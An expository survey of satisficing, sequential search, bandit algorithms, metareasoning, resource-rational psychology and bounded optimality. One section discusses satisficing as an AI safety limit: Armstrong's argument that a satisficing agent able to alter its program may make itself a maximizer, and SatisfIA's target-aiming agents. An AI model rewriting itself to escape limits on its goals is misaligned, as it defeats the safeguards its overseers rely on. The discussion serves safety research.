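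Bhardwaj and Chatterjee (2026) prove in *Decisions over Sequences* that, when options are of finitely many kinds and may arrive in any order, a rule that stops on every possible sequence always stops within some fixed number of options. Suppose there were no such number. Then some sequences would keep the agent going for arbitrarily long. Because there are finitely many kinds of option, infinitely many of these sequences must begin with the same kind, infinitely many of those must also share the second, and so on. Together, these shared choices form a single sequence on which the agent never stops, which contradicts the assumption. A rule with a fixed aspiration level may never stop, since every option might fall short of it. The rule with a falling level always stops, because the level reaches zero after 40 rejections and the agent takes the next option.

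Bhardwaj and Chatterjee connect the result with two classic models. In John McCall's model of job search, the worker knows the distribution of wages and accepts the first offer at or above a fixed wage, so the search could go on forever, though the probability of this is zero. In Michael Rothschild's model, a buyer has to learn the distribution of prices while searching, and the optimal search always ends. An optimizing agent can therefore also start without knowing the distribution, but it needs prior beliefs about which distributions are likely and has to revise them after each price.

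Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) defend simple rules on other grounds. They reject the idea that bounded rationality is either optimization under constraints or a catalogue of errors, and define it as a fit between the mind and its environment. A satisficing rule for sequential search is one of their two main examples of how a simple method can make good choices by exploiting how information is arranged in the environment. On this view, an aspiration level should be judged by how well it works in the environment where the agent uses it. The table above is a small test of this kind, in which only the person judging the rule needs to know the distribution. Simon said that the two viewpoints aren't opposed, since an agent may also adjust its aspiration level rationally. The practical difference is whether the agent has a good enough record of past options to estimate the distribution, as the trader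 with years of takings does, unlike somebody selling a house for the first time.

### How people stop

A person's final choices can't show whether they satisfice. If the person always looks at options in the same order, satisficing produces the same choices as maximizing some utility function. If the order varies, satisficing is compatible with any choice, because whatever the person chose may have been the first option they looked at, and good enough.

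Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, avoided this problem by recording how choices changed while people were still thinking. Each option was a sum of money, written as a string of additions and subtractions that participants had to calculate. Since everybody prefers more money, the researchers could tell a good choice from a bad one. The strings had either three or seven operations, and the lists had 10, 20 or 40 options, making six versions of the task. Participants could select an option at any time and change it later. Their payment depended on what they had selected at a random moment, a method Caplin and Dean had developed to give people a reason to switch whenever they found a better option.

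Participants regularly missed the best option. Most searched one option at a time, switched when they found something better, and stopped once they had reached a certain level. The researchers estimated these levels from the data (in dollars):

| Options on the list | Three operations | Seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.54 | 6.36 |
| 20 | 11.18 | 9.95 |
| 40 | 15.54 | 10.84 |

Longer sums take more effort, so the theory of optimal search predicts that people will set a lower level for them, and the participants did. But the theory also predicts that the length of the list makes no difference, since a reservation value depends only on the effort the next evaluation takes and the value it might reveal. The participants' levels rose steeply with the length of the list, perhaps because people expect a longer list to contain something better and hold out for it. They stopped as Simon described,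 but the optimal-search formula doesn't explain where they set their levels.

Other evidence is also mixed. In *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, Dean (2017) derives two predictions for when researchers can see which options a person has examined. The person should choose the last option they examined, unless they examined them all, and should be less likely to keep searching the better their best option so far is. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eye movements as they chose under time pressure. The participants were good at picking the best option they had seen, and their rule for stopping combined features of optimal search and satisficing. They also looked more often at certain parts of the display, which biased their choices.

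*Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market* (Brown, Flinn and Schotter, 2011) starts from a puzzle in labour economics. Standard models imply that an unemployed person should hold out for the same wage throughout the search, but the evidence strongly suggests that people lower their demands as time passes. A falling aspiration level would produce this pattern, but so would optimal search by someone who faces a deadline, such as the end of their savings, or who discovers that offers are worse than expected.

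### Learning which options are good enough

In all these cases, the agent learns an option's value by examining it once. But a commuter who tries a new route learns only how long it took that morning. Problems like the commuter's are called multi-armed bandits, after slot machines. The agent repeatedly chooses among options, or arms, each of which gives random rewards with an unknown average. The usual measure of failure is regret, which adds up how far each chosen arm's average reward falls below the best arm's.

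Thomas Michel, Ronald Ortner and colleagues changed the agent's aim to finding an arm whose average reward is above an aspiration level S. Their algorithm, SAT-UCB, chooses among the arms that have averaged at least S so far. If there are none, it explores using the kind of formula used in Monte Carlo tree search, which gives a bonus to rarely tried arms. Their version of regret counts only the amount by which a chosen arm's average falls below S.

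When at least one arm's true average is above S, they proved that this satisficing regret stays below a fixed limit, however long the agent continues. Ordinary regret has no such limit in general, because an agent that wants the best arm has to keep returning to arms that look slightly worse, in case it was unlucky with them. Its regret grows with the logarithm of the number of trials. A satisficing agent only has to find out whether an arm is above or below S. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, S is 0.6 and an arm's true average is 0.8, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the arm still looks unsatisfactory to about 1.8% after 50 tries and 0.03% after 100. This chance shrinks so quickly that the expected number of mistakes adds up to a finite total.

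Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study a simpler rule, called risk-sensitive satisficing. The agent gives each arm the score

(share of all trials spent on the arm) × (its average reward so far − S),

and picks the arm with the highest score. Suppose that arm A has averaged 0.5 over 80 trials and arm B 0.4 over 20. With S at 0.45, A scores 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and B scores 0.2 × (−0.05) = −0.01, so the agent stays with A. With S at 0.6, A scores −0.08 and B −0.04, so the agent tries B. An agent that has found something satisfactory therefore prefers what it knows well, and an agent that hasn't prefers what it knows least. Experiments on foraging have found a similar switch in animals, which tend to choose the more variable food source when they are getting less than they need.

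An earlier proof by Tamatsukuri and Takahashi shows that even the ordinary regret of this rule is finite if S lies between the averages of the best and second-best arms. If we multiply an arm's score by the total number of trials, each new trial of that arm adds the reward minus S to the result. On average this raises the best arm's scaled score and lowers any other arm's, so an agent that has settled on the wrong arm eventually leaves it. But an agent would need to know a good deal about the arms to place S in that gap. If S is too low, the agent may stay permanently with an arm that is satisfactory but not the best, which is what a satisficer is supposed to do.

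If S is above every arm, the search never settles. Shinriki and colleagues explain this by adding S to each score, which doesn't change the ranking and turns the score into an estimate of the arm's value:

(1 − share) × S + share × (average reward so far).

The smaller an arm's share of the trials, the closer its estimate is to S. An abandoned arm's estimate therefore drifts back towards S, even though the agent keeps all its data. This does no harm if the arm in use averages more than S. But if S is 1 and the arm in use averages 0.8, the abandoned arm's estimate eventually becomes the higher of the two and the agent goes back to it. With two arms that average 0.8 and 0.2, the estimates are equal when the agent spends 80% of its trials on the better arm and 20% on the worse one. The agent keeps to this split indefinitely and loses an average of 0.12 per trial compared with always using the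 better arm.

Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of eight arms with random success rates. With the level S halfway between the best two arms, their rule had less regret than an improved version of SAT-UCB. With S at 1, its regret grew linearly. They then let the agent lower S as it gathered evidence. If two arms have averaged 0.8 and 0.2 so far, their formula sets S at about 0.85 after three tries of the worse arm and 0.81 after five. S falls towards the best arm's average as the agent becomes surer that the other arm is worse. With this adjustment, the rule had less regret than the improved SAT-UCB in the simulations, even when S started at 1. The proof of finite regret doesn't cover a moving level, and the researchers tested the adjustment on only one type of problem, but the result supports Simon's suggestion that an agent should lower its standard when it keeps failing.

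### When good enough is as hard as best

The calculations so far assume that the agent can have another option whenever it pays for one. If the agent has to construct its options, a high aspiration level may save it nothing. Take the planner who wants a round trip through 20 towns and would be satisfied with any route of at most 1,000 km. Suppose there were a fast method for deciding, for any network of roads and any length, whether a route that short exists. The planner could use it to find the shortest route of all:

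1. If distances are in whole kilometres and the shortest route is under 16,384 km, 14 questions are enough to find its exact length, because each answer halves the range.
2. The planner then deletes one road from the map and asks whether a route of that length still exists. If not, the planner puts the road back. After going through all 190 roads, only a shortest route is left.

A fast method for meeting any threshold would therefore be a fast method for finding the optimum. Computer scientists don't expect to find either, since a method that stayed fast as the number of towns grew would show that P = NP. (Twenty towns are no trouble for a modern computer.)

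Simon compared satisficing with the feasibility test in linear programming, which checks whether any plan meets a list of requirements, such as limits on steel and labour. An agent that adds a minimum pay-off to the list doesn't have to check whether a better plan exists. The comparison is correct, but an agent that can quickly test whether any given pay-off is feasible can also home in on the highest one by raising and lowering the requirement.

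Satisficing saves computation when satisfactory options are common or easy to construct. For the round trip, suppose a detour is never shorter than the direct road. The planner can quickly find the shortest set of roads that connects all the towns. Its length T can't exceed that of the shortest round trip, because a round trip with one road removed also connects all the towns. Travelling along every road in the set once in each direction takes 2T, and skipping towns already visited doesn't make the trip longer. So a planner who accepts any route no longer than 2T can always find one quickly, and it will be at most twice as long as the best route. There may be no fast way to find a route within 1% of the best.

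A falling aspiration level ensures that the agent ends up with an option, but on a hard problem the level may have to fall a long way before the agent finds one that meets it.

### Satisficing as a limit on goals

A low aspiration level can also be intended to restrict what an agent does, whether or not it saves computation. Some AI safety researchers worry that a very capable agent that maximizes utility might use every available resource to gain a little more of it. An agent that stops once it reaches its aspiration level might interfere less with the rest of the world.

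Armstrong (2011) argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that satisficing is a weak safeguard. His satisficer accepts any act that raises its expected utility to a set level. If it can alter its own program, one such act is to turn itself into a maximizer. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so becoming a maximizer with the same utility function generally leads to at least as much expected utility. If the task is complicated and the program is easy to rewrite, becoming a maximizer is the easier way to reach the set level.

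A reader of the post gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its level only by becoming a maximizer. An agent that values paperclips, and has a level of 9, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, it can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. A satisficer would take the 9, so before the toss it can expect (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below its level. A maximizer would refuse the 9 to get 10, so it can expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

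Other readers replied that the case depends on what the limit applies to. Armstrong's agent limits its expected number of paperclips. If its utility stopped rising at 9 paperclips instead, the tenth would add no utility and both strategies would come to 8.5, so the agent would have no reason to change. The two designs also differ over gambles. A 10^−100 probability of getting 10^101 paperclips gives an expected 10, which satisfies Armstrong's agent, while an agent with capped utility would much prefer 9 for certain. But the agent with capped utility is also a maximizer, and will keep making itself slightly more certain that it has 9 paperclips, for instance by recounting them, as long as any doubt remains. An agent that chooses a whole strategy before the toss could also plan to refuse the 9 without rewriting anything, though it would then be acting just as a maximizer does.

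The title of Armstrong's post is stronger than its argument supports. A satisficer has no preference among acts that reach the level, and becoming a maximizer is only one such act. Which act it takes depends on the order in which it considers them, or on some other rule that the definition leaves open. This is still a serious defect in a safeguard, because the definition does not exclude the dangerous acts. The definition of a quantilizer, by contrast, specifies the probability of choosing each acceptable option.

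In SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that don't maximize, the agent tries to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a target, rather than at least as large, as a satisficer would. Overshooting the target counts as failure, so the agent gains nothing by becoming a maximizer.

The agent works out the highest and lowest expected totals it could achieve from each situation. If its model of the world is correct, it can meet the target on average if and only if the target lies between these two figures. This is because it can choose at random between the policy that maximizes the total and the one that minimizes it, with the probabilities set to give the right average. SatisfIA points out that this would be catastrophic in practice. An agent tasked with restoring the earth's pre-industrial temperature might choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse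 effect.

The project's algorithm looks for moderate acts instead. At each step it picks one act that can aim at or below the target and another that can aim at or above it, then chooses between them at random, with probabilities set to meet the target on average. It then passes a suitable target on to the next step. In SatisfIA's example, an agent goes shopping for apples. It can walk to the market, which always gets it there in time, or take public transport, which does so with probability 2/3. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples, so taking transport can yield between 2 and 4 apples on average. If the agent takes transport with a target of 3, halfway between these limits, it aims for 4.5 once it reaches the market, halfway between the limits of 3 and 6 there. It does this by buying one or two packs with equal probability. Since it reaches the market in time with probability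 2/3, it gets 2/3 × 4.5 = 3 apples on average.

Usually only one policy, or a few equivalent ones, will maximize a quantity, but many will hit a target between its minimum and maximum. To get 4 apples on average, the agent can take transport and always buy two packs, or walk and buy the second pack one time in three. The first policy brings home 6 apples or none, with a variance of 8, and the second brings home 6 or 3, with a variance of 2. SatisfIA proposes using this freedom to choose the policy that does best on some general measure of safety, such as how much it changes the world or how predictable it is.

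The guarantee covers only the expected total, so everything else depends on how good these safety measures are. It also assumes a correct model of the world, with a finite number of states and no way to return to an earlier one. SatisfIA requires programmers to write the decision procedure by hand and keep it separate from the world model, which rules out an agent that consists of a single trained neural network. The method also doesn't help an agent that is short of computation. To find out which targets it can reach, the agent must solve the whole planning problem twice, for the highest total and for the lowest, whereas a maximizer solves it only once.

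## Deciding whether more computation is worth its cost

An agent can use a reservation value to decide whether examining one more option is worth the computation. It can make the same decision about any other piece of thinking, such as checking a figure, running another simulation or looking one move further ahead. Making these decisions is called metareasoning.

### The value of computation

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea to 1968, when J. E. Matheson noted that decision theory could guide the choice of computations and I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control search in chess. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a general theory, which they set out in 1991. Its central quantity is the value of computation. If the agent will act immediately after computation c, this is

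VOC(c) = E[ max over a of EU_c(a) ] − EU(a0) − cost(c).

Here a0 is the act the agent now prefers, EU(a0) is its current estimate of that act's expected utility, and EU_c(a) is its estimate for act a after computation c. The agent doesn't know the result of c in advance, so it averages over the possible results.

Take the trader at the football ground, who puts home souvenirs (act A) at 5.0 and visitors' souvenirs (act B) at 4.7. Suppose that going through an old account book would lower the estimate for A to 3.0 with probability 0.2 and raise it to 5.5 otherwise. These figures average 5.0, as West's martingale assumption requires. After a bad result the trader would switch to B, so choosing after the check is worth

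0.2 × 4.7 + 0.8 × 5.5 = 5.34.

The check is therefore worth making if it costs less than 0.34. The whole gain comes from the one case in five where the trader switches and gets 4.7 instead of 3.0. If the bad result lowered A only to 4.8, the trader would stock home souvenirs either way, and the check would be worth nothing even if it made the trader's estimates much more accurate.

West's limit on reversals concerned only how likely further thought is to change a preference. The value of computation also depends on how much the agent would gain from the change and on the resources the thinking uses. To calculate this value, the agent needs probabilities for results it hasn't computed yet, and it can usually get these only from experience with similar computations.

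### Looking only one step ahead

The formula can go wrong if the agent doesn't have to act immediately after the computation. Suppose a programmer can make a safe change worth 1, or a riskier one worth 1.8 if the data are already sorted and fit in memory, and 0 otherwise. Each condition independently holds with probability 0.5, so the riskier change has an expected value of 0.45.

If the programmer checks one condition and finds that it holds, the riskier change is worth 0.9, still less than 1. Neither check can change the choice on its own, so the formula gives each a value of zero minus its cost. But checking both reveals, with probability 0.25, that the riskier change will work, and the programmer then gains 0.8, so the two checks together are worth 0.2 before costs. Making the second check only if the first condition holds is better still, because it takes 1.5 checks on average instead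 of 2. If each check costs 0.1, the programmer gains 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 overall.

Hay and colleagues call an agent that looks only one computation ahead myopic. They prove that whenever this agent computes, the best policy does too, because it could at least perform that one computation and then stop. The myopic agent may, however, stop too early. It is certainly right to stop if it would also stop in every situation that further computation could lead to. The programmer's case does not meet this condition, because after one successful check the other is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 before costs.

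Looking one step ahead can still work well in practice. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald showed that the assumption behind it is "untenable in general", but used it anyway in a program for the board game Othello. The program soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips only lines of play that cannot affect the result, and examined significantly fewer positions. Both programs judged positions in the same way.

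### Computations as acts

*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), a paper on reasoning in language models, gives the general reason why one-step calculations fail: the value of exploring one branch of a plan depends on whether the agent will go on to explore others. Choosing computations is therefore itself a problem of planning several steps ahead. Hay and colleagues treat it as a Markov decision process, like the robot's journey across a building, but with these parts:

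- a state is the list of results the agent has obtained so far;
- the acts are the available computations, plus the act of stopping;
- the transition probabilities say how likely each result is, given the earlier ones;
- each computation has a reward of −c, and stopping has a reward equal to the estimated utility of the best act.

The programmer can solve this process by working backwards. After one successful check, stopping is worth 1 and making the second check is worth −0.1 + 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3. At the start, stopping is worth 1 and making the first check is worth −0.1 + 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.05, so the programmer should make the first check even though it can't change the choice by itself. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation assuming that the agent continues optimally afterwards. By this definition the first check is worth 0.05, whereas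 the one-step formula gives −0.1.

*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) handles a fixed budget within the same scheme by adding the remaining budget to the state and letting the agent choose only computations that fit within it. A programmer who has time for only one check should not run it.

Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Perfect information is worth 0.2 to the programmer, so the limit is an average of 2 checks, and the actual average is 1.5. A rational agent can still spend more on a particular decision than the decision is worth.

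Their counterexample has one act that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Success is worth 1, and each simulation of the second act costs 0.006. The best policy is to keep simulating until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. With probability 4/9, the first two simulations give one success and one failure, which leaves the agent with the same beliefs it started with. Simulating was worthwhile then, so it still is, however much the agent has already spent. About one decision in 290 takes more than 14 simulations, which together cost more than 0.083, the expected gain from learning the second act's success rate for certain.

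### The cost of choosing computations well

Weitzman's rule could score each option separately because the agent had to examine an option before taking it. If the agent may act on a rough estimate, no such score exists in general. In another of Hay and colleagues' examples, the best option to examine first depends on the value of a third option. The first option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and the second 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal probability, and finding out either value reduces the payoff by 0.2. If the third option is certain to be worth 0, the agent should examine the first option first, which gives an expected net value of 1.05, compared with 1.01 for starting with the second. If the third is certain to be worth 1, the agent should start with the second, which gives 1.20, compared with 1.14 for starting with the first.

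The agent therefore has to consider all the acts together, and the number of states grows very quickly. With 25 acts and at most ten simulations, each a success or a failure, there are already about 75 billion possible records of successes and failures. Solving the process exactly may be far harder than the original choice. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, make the related point that resources spent on metareasoning are no longer available for carrying out a solution, so an agent also has to decide how to divide them. (Deciding how to make that division raises the same problem again.)

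Hay and colleagues propose a compromise, the blinkered policy. For each act, the agent finds the best plan for running any number of computations about that act alone, treating its estimates for the others as fixed. This would solve the programmer's problem, since both checks concern the same change. With a penalty of 0.001 per simulation, a plan for one act involves at most 247 simulations and about 31,000 states, so 25 acts require 25 manageable calculations. In tests on 25 acts with unknown success rates, the blinkered policy did better than every other method the researchers tried. The myopic policy stopped improving as the penalty fell, because it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

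Hay and colleagues also applied the value of computation to Monte Carlo tree search. Kocsis and Szepesvári's formula for choosing which act to simulate comes from bandit problems, where each trial is a real act and trying a bad one loses reward. Simulating a bad act does no more harm than simulating a good one, so Hay and colleagues argue that the formula gives too few simulations to acts with low estimates. The formula also has no rule for when to stop simulating.

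Their alternative uses Hoeffding's inequality to put an upper limit on how much further simulations of each possible move could gain. It stops when this limit is low for every move and saves the unused simulations for later in the game. They added the method to a strong Go program, using it only at the first step of the search, and played the modified program against the original on a small board. With 10,000 simulations per move, the modified program won 64% of the games. Its advantage was greatest at intermediate budgets, because stopping early leads to poor moves when there are very few simulations, and saving simulations adds little when there are very many. They had to set the stopping threshold by trial and error in games against the same opponent, so the result doesn't show that the method could find the right threshold for a new task.

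### Anytime algorithms

Often an agent controls only how long a program runs, not its individual computations. An anytime algorithm is a program that can stop whenever the agent needs an answer and return the best one found so far. The planner with 20 towns could use one that starts with a rough route and keeps looking for improvements. An anytime algorithm's performance profile shows how good its answer is, on average, after each length of running time.

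Suppose a delivery firm has the profile below from earlier trips, and each minute of delay costs as much as driving 3 km:

| Minutes of computing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average route (km) | 930 | 914 | 906 | 902 | 900 | 899 |
| Route plus cost of delay (km) | 930 | 917 | 912 | 911 | 912 | 914 |

The firm should stop after three minutes, because the fourth would save only 2 km. Comparing the next minute's saving with its cost works here because each minute saves less than the one before. If the program typically made no progress for two minutes and then found a much better route, a firm using this rule would stop it at once and repeat the programmer's mistake.

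Performance profiles also help an agent divide its time between problems. Suppose a second van needs a route, and successive minutes of computing would shorten it by 10, 9, 7 and 3 km. Both vans leave in four minutes. The firm can assign each minute to the van whose route it would shorten more. The four largest savings are 16, 10, 9 and 8 km, so each van gets two minutes. This works if each extra minute on a route saves less than the one before and the two problems are independent. If one program estimates travel times and another uses them to plan the route, the second program's profile depends on the quality of the first one's answer, so the firm has to schedule the two together. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys methods for combining several anytime algorithms in this way.

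A profile describes average performance, but today's trip may be unusual. If the route is only 5 km shorter after two minutes, instead of the usual 24 km, the program may be stuck or may have started with a route that was already good. The firm can't tell which from the length of its current route, because it doesn't know how long the shortest one would be. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, object that existing methods for deciding when to stop need a lot of preparation, which makes them less practical and less accurate. They propose predicting performance while the program is running.

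### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists have used the same trade-off to explain how people think. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, ask which mental strategy would be best for somebody with a human brain. If H is the set of strategies that the brain can carry out, the best one is the h in H that maximizes

E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h],

where u is the utility of the resulting decision or belief, and the cost covers the time and mental resources that the person could have used for something else.

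To apply this, a researcher first describes the problem that some part of the mind has to solve. The researcher then assumes which mental operations are available and how much time and effort each takes, derives the best strategy, and compares its predictions with what people do. If they differ, the researcher can revise the problem description or the assumptions and start again.

People don't have to perform this calculation themselves. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution, development and learning have already done most of it, often producing a simple rule. They interpret satisficing as one such rule, much as many economists do. The method can also show that people think too much. When participants judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and try to earn as much as possible in a limited time, they tend to gather more evidence than the best strategy requires.

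### A planning experiment

*Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022) tested the approach with a task that made planning visible. Participants moved a cartoon spider through a web in three steps. Each of the 16 places it could visit had a hidden value of −10, −5, 5 or 10 points, all equally likely. Participants could click to reveal the value of any place next to the start or next to a place they had already revealed. Each click caused a three-second delay, and participants could stop clicking and move at any time.

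A click therefore stood for one computation, and the researchers could work out the best policy for clicking and stopping. They estimated the cost of a click from the data. The rival models included random clicking, the myopic policy and 48 rules of thumb, which combined three orders of search with four ways of limiting it, such as stopping at a satisfactory path or looking only a certain number of steps ahead. Callaway and colleagues fitted each model to part of a participant's data and tested it on the rest.

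The 95 participants in the analysis earned 4.94 points more per round than random clicking would have, and only 0.92 less than the best possible result for the number of clicks they made. The optimal model predicted their behaviour better overall than any rival model, and much better than the myopic policy. In the optimal model, a large lead of the best path over the next best favours stopping, because another click is then unlikely to change the choice. Participants were also more likely to stop when the lead was large, but its size influenced them less than the model predicts.

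The evidence for individuals was less clear. The optimal model best fitted 45 participants, but 41 behaved more like one of the rules that always explore the path that looks best so far. Such a rule earns nearly as much as the optimal policy in this task, so the experiment is better evidence that people planned efficiently than that they planned optimally. Clicking may also differ from planning in the head, because participants didn't have to remember the revealed values, which stayed on the screen.

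### Choosing costs after the fact

A researcher who is free to revise the assumed effort of each option whenever a prediction fails could make any behaviour look optimal, by assuming that what people did takes no effort and everything else takes a lot. Ho and colleagues, for instance, did not base the penalty in their maze model on any measurement.

Callaway and colleagues' later experiments led to such a revision. When participants could reveal values in any order, they tended to work forwards from the start, even when other orders were equally good under the optimal model. The researchers added a preference for working forwards to the models, which then predicted behaviour considerably better. They suggested that thinking about a plan out of order may take extra effort. In a road-trip planning task, the optimal model fitted best with this preference, but without it a simple rule that looks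 at the nearest places first did better.

Lieder and Griffiths's method partly guards against the objection. They want assumptions about mental limits to rest on the available evidence, and they allow a researcher to stop revising those assumptions once they are realistic enough, even if people still depart substantially from the predictions. The departure then counts as evidence that people aren't optimal. Lieder and Griffiths describe resource rationality as "a methodological device" for turning assumptions into precise models. But Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that they sometimes seem to slip from using the device to claiming that people really are resource-rational. If a researcher keeps adjusting the assumed limits until the model fits, the fit can't support that claim.

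A model with few adjustable costs can still make wrong predictions when the task changes. In another experiment, Callaway and colleagues put the large gains and losses at either the beginning or the end of each path. The optimal model predicted that people would sample the start of several paths in the first case and follow one path to its end in the second, and they did. With a single cost per click, the model could produce both patterns only because the tasks differed. In a third version, where large values could appear anywhere, a rule of thumb predicted behaviour better than the optimal model. A stricter test would be to estimate each person's cost per click with a three-second delay, double the delay, and predict in advance how many fewer clicks that person will make.

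## What counts as rational for an agent with limited computation

Metareasoning takes computation too, so an agent could ask whether it is worthwhile, then whether that question is worth asking, and so on without end. If rational choice required settling all these questions, no real agent would ever choose rationally. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have responded by asking whether a standard of rationality should apply to the act, the thinking behind it, or the program that does the thinking.

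### The regress and its twin

*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. The simplest description of the problem lists only sums of money. A fuller one adds methods of choosing a sum, and a still fuller one adds ways of selecting a method. Each description improves on the one before for the same reason, so there is no obvious place to stop.

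The other paradox is that a good method can lead to a bad choice. A traveller decides to book the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of her conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She passes up an excellent room at $100 because it is six miles away, and books a barely satisfactory one near the top of her price range. Satisficing was a sensible way to choose, but she had more reason to take the room she rejected. The economist Frank Knight accepted the apparent contradiction, writing in 1921 that it can be rational "to be irrational" when deliberation is more trouble than it is worth.

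Many theorists, including Simon, avoid the contradiction by calling an act rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, an approach Thorstad names the way of indirection. The traveller's booking is then rational because her method was. To stop the regress, some economists extend the series of decision problems to a limit and let the best option at that limit determine the choice at every level below. Others look for a level beyond which further deliberation always leads to the same act. Both approaches end the regress in theory, but the limit may lie beyond infinitely many levels, which no bounded agent could consider. In one such model, a solution exists only if deliberation leads to the same act whatever the world is like, so the agent ignores its evidence.

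Thorstad's main objection is that, under indirection, a policy, the reasoning it allows and the resulting answer all get the same verdict, though they can deserve different ones. For example, suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although it costs 5. Catching every such mistake would require checking every quick answer, which would take more effort than it was worth. Letting the quick answer through may therefore be a rational policy, but the answer and the reasoning behind it are still bad.

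Another response, the way of weakening, requires only that acts be good enough. Thorstad objects that this would allow a home-seller to turn down a higher price that involved no extra delay or risk. Weakening the requirement doesn't stop the regress either. Jon Elster proposed that an agent should at some point simply satisfice, but satisficing requires an aspiration level and an order of search, and the agent may have to deliberate about both.

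Thorstad's own proposal, level separation, keeps the maximizing standard and applies it to each level directly. Booking a room is rational if no other room has higher expected utility. Choosing by satisficing is rational if no other method has higher expected utility once the effort of deliberating is included. The traveller therefore deliberated rationally and acted irrationally, and neither verdict depends on the other. An agent faces a level only if it has options there, which is usually true of just the first few levels. At a high level, the best option may be not to deliberate.

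This solves the regress problem for assessment, because any one level can be judged without finishing an infinite series. But the agent still needs something other than further deliberation to make it stop thinking, and Thorstad suggests that people rely on feelings that arise while they think. His standard for acts is also still very demanding. If expected utilities must come from coherent probabilities, somebody who can't factor 82,717 in ten seconds acts irrationally by giving the wrong answer, however well they used the time.

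### Judging the program

A designer can avoid the regress by assessing whole programs. Russell and Subramanian made this idea precise in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) and called it bounded optimality. They contrast a bounded-optimal program with a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long, and with one that selects the best computations for every move, a task that may be harder than choosing the move.

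Let L be the set of programs that a machine M can run, and E a set of environments with a probability for each. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on M in these environments. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program l in L that maximizes

V(l, M, E).

A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2^26 bits, so it can hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs. Because this number is finite, at least one of the programs must have the best expected results in tournament chess. If a program loses on time because it spends too long choosing what to compute, its value V falls, so the definition needs no separate rule for metareasoning.

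Russell and Subramanian's main example is a mail sorter that has to read the postcode on each letter before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has three procedures: a fast one that takes 2 seconds and is right 20% of the time, a medium one that takes 5 seconds and is right 50% of the time, and a slow one that takes 7 seconds and is right 70% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the machine then uses the answer of the best procedure it has completed. If it runs the fast procedure and then the medium one, it has the first answer after 2 seconds and the second after 7, so its expected success rate is

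0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The medium procedure alone does equally well, and no program does better. The slow procedure alone comes to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The slow procedure would be the better choice for a letter that leaves the machine 8 seconds, but this doesn't count against the program, which has to handle every letter. In simulations with 40 neural networks of different speeds, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network at the most productive letter rate, with no extra computing power.

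The agent escapes the regress because the designer chooses its program. Russell and Subramanian provide algorithms that use the procedures' accuracy, their running times and the distribution of deadlines to build the best sequence of procedures. A learning algorithm can supply the procedures and estimate their accuracy, but in Russell and Subramanian's scheme it also runs outside the agent. The designer still has limited time to solve a hard problem. For example, nobody knows the best chess program for the 8-megabyte machine.

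Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program that meets it would do at least as well as any rival in sufficiently complex environments if its own machine were faster by some fixed factor. For the mail sorter, a designer can meet this standard without knowing the deadlines. The machine runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. To match a program designed for a deadline of t seconds, it has to complete the first run designed for at least t seconds, which is designed for less than 2t. That run and the earlier ones take less than 4t seconds in total, so a machine four times as fast finishes them in time.

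### Charging for computation and limiting memory

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) reviews two ways economists have built computation into the choice itself. In one model, the agent chooses an algorithm (formally, a Turing machine), and the agent's utility depends on the algorithm's complexity as well as its output. Complexity might mean running time, memory or how hard the algorithm is to think of.

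Suppose an agent has to say whether a number is prime. It wins $1,000 for a correct answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 for passing. An agent that knew everything about its algorithms would pick one that immediately printed the right answer. Halpern and colleagues represent an agent without this knowledge by giving it probabilities over what each algorithm will output and how long it will take. Some of the possibilities it considers are mathematically impossible, such as a prime number being composite. The agent may then prefer to run a quick test and take the $1 when the number is difficult.

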